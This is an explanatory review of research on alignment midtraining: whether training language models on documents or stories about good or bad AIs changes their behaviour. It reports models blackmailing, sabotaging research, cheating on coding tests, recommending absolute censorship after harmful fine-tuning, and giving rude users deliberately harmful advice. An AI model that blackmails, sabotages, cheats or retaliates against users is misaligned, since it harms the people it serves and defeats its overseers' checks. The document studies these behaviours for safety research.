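Reinforcement learning often rewards something other than acceptable behaviour, such as correct code. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) studies such a case. The researchers used three copies of a model about the size of o4-mini, one of OpenAI's reasoning models. They trained one copy on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents about good AIs, a second on as many documents about bad AIs, and a third on neither. They then trained all three to reason about mathematics, coding and other questions, partly through reinforcement learning, without any safety training.

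On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the three models ranked in the expected order, though the differences were smaller than in the original study and all three mostly chose well. The model trained on text about good AIs and the model trained on text about bad AIs scored about the same on five of seven chat-based tests. The model trained on text about bad AIs did better on a test of concern for people's long-term wellbeing, and the model trained on text about good AIs did better on a test of blackmail. In tests where the models worked as agents, such as coding problems they could pass only by cheating, the three models' average scores did not differ significantly.

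Models trained on either kind of document were at least as aligned as the control on every chat test. OpenAI suggests that training on any documents about alignment may make the subject more prominent for a model, in which case the documents' topic would matter more than how the AIs in them behave.

OpenAI's result seriously limits Tice and colleagues' findings but does not refute Anthropic's. OpenAI used documents tied to particular dilemmas, while Anthropic's covered a whole constitution and included stories with much more detail about the AI's reasons. Blackmail, Anthropic's main measure, was also the only chat test on which OpenAI's good documents did better than its bad ones. OpenAI left out safety training to isolate the effect of the documents, whereas Anthropic combined its documents with safety training.

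### How easily later training removes the effect

Brazilek and Tidmarsh found that a value learned from documents can disappear quickly during later training. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on about 3,000 synthetic documents that link being a good AI with compassion for animals. The documents read like institutional reports rather than stories. On a test of 26 questions about animal welfare, the model scored 77%, compared with 40% for a model trained on questions and answers with similar content. This advantage was gone after 5,000 examples of unrelated fine-tuning.

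The first comparison is uneven because the documents gave the model about 27 times as many relevant tokens as the answers did. The loss of the advantage is harder to dismiss. But Brazilek and Tidmarsh used about 5 million tokens of documents, while Tice and colleagues used at least 500 million, so quantity may explain why only one effect faded.

Tice and colleagues also tested how their finished models changed after training on another 728 million tokens of Python code and multiple-choice questions. In the revised version of *Alignment Pretraining*, each model stayed at about the same level of misalignment as before this extra training. An earlier forum draft had reported that such harmless training made models drift back towards their behaviour before post-training.

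Training on text about good AIs did not prevent misalignment after harmful fine-tuning. Fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad advice can make it behave badly in general, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned their four main models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about sport, and all four became broadly misaligned. When asked what it would do as ruler of the world, the model trained on text about good AIs recommended absolute censorship.

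### A norm, a character or the expected answer

A model that stops blackmailing people in a test may have learned a norm against blackmail. It may instead have learned to play a character who would not blackmail anyone, or to recognise the kind of question where the honest option is correct.

Kutasov and colleagues found evidence that a model can learn to pass a test without learning much else. They fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI refusing temptations much like those in the three tests. Misalignment on the tests fell only from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. However, training on situations so similar to the tests did not reduce misalignment on a broader assessment.

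Training worked better with conversations in which a user, not the AI, faces the dilemma and asks for advice. With only 3 million tokens, these conversations matched the best result from the test-like examples and also improved the broader assessment. A model that had only learned to recognise the test should not have gained so much from conversations that look very different from it. Sonnet 4 also finished pretraining before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, so it could not have read about it. It could still have recognised an artificial situation as a test, and OpenAI says future experiments should control for this kind of awareness.

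The evidence that models learn characters is stronger. Sonnet 4 sabotaged research considerably more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, whereas a norm should hold whatever the AI is called. Even after training on the constitution, models answered "what does Claude think" and "what do you think" differently, which Kutasov and colleagues take as a sign that the model does not fully identify with the character.

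*Story Imprinting* (2026) separates characters from word patterns more directly. The researchers fine-tuned the model Kimi-K2.6 on 8,000 stories about human helpers that included no AIs. In half of the stories the helper is kind, and in some of these he starts talking about bees when someone tells him not to do something. In the other half the helper is dismissive, and he responds to the same words by talking about crows. The researchers also swapped the animals, in case one was easier to learn.

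In ordinary conversations after this training, the model showed the kind helper's habit about 50% of the time and the dismissive helper's about 10% of the time. When the researchers told the model to be dismissive, the dismissive helper's habit became the more common one. The model had therefore learned both habits, and which one it showed depended on the character it was playing. If it had learned only that "don't" is followed by talk of a certain animal, the instruction should have made no difference.

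Good behaviour learned this way may depend on the model staying in character. But a rule against theft might persist better than a meaningless habit such as talking about bees, and the experiment with animals cannot show whether it would.

### How far this bears on everyday manners

Most of these tests concern deception, sabotage, blackmail or resistance to being shut down. *Goofus and Gallant* mostly teaches everyday manners, and a model that refused to do any of these things could still interrupt people or push into a queue. Tice and colleagues gave their models a personality test that includes agreeableness, and found only minimal differences between them on the five main traits. They conclude that their documents may have a fairly narrow effect. Anthropic's stories are closer to manners, since many show an AI handling a difficult conversation well, but their published results mostly concern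 blackmail and similar offences.

The closest evidence is another experiment in *Story Imprinting*. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 stories in which one person helps another with everyday matters such as planning a trip. In 100 of the stories, the person asking for help becomes insulting, and the helper responds with friendly-sounding but harmful advice. The fine-tuned model gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations where the user became rude, and in none where the user stayed polite. A model trained only on the harmless stories did so in 0.9% of the rude conversations, so the 100 stories were enough to teach the model to retaliate.

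Stories can also teach a model attitudes that no character states. In another experiment, the helpers gave good advice about spreadsheets, but the narrator described body language that suggested they disliked the work. After training on these stories, Kimi-K2.6 chose a spreadsheet task over comforting someone 16% of the time, compared with 43% after neutral stories. When the body language suggested that the helpers liked spreadsheets, the figure was 66%. Someone writing stories to teach politeness would therefore have to check the narration as well as the characters' actions. A model might learn contempt from a story in which a shop assistant serves every customer courteously while the narrator describes his contempt for them.

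These experiments show that stories can change how a model treats people in conversation, at least for a while. None trains a model on stories about queuing, sharing or paying and then gives it a task it could finish sooner by breaking the norm. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues' sales task could be used to test this, with half the models first trained on stories about clerks who stay honest even when it means missing their quotas.
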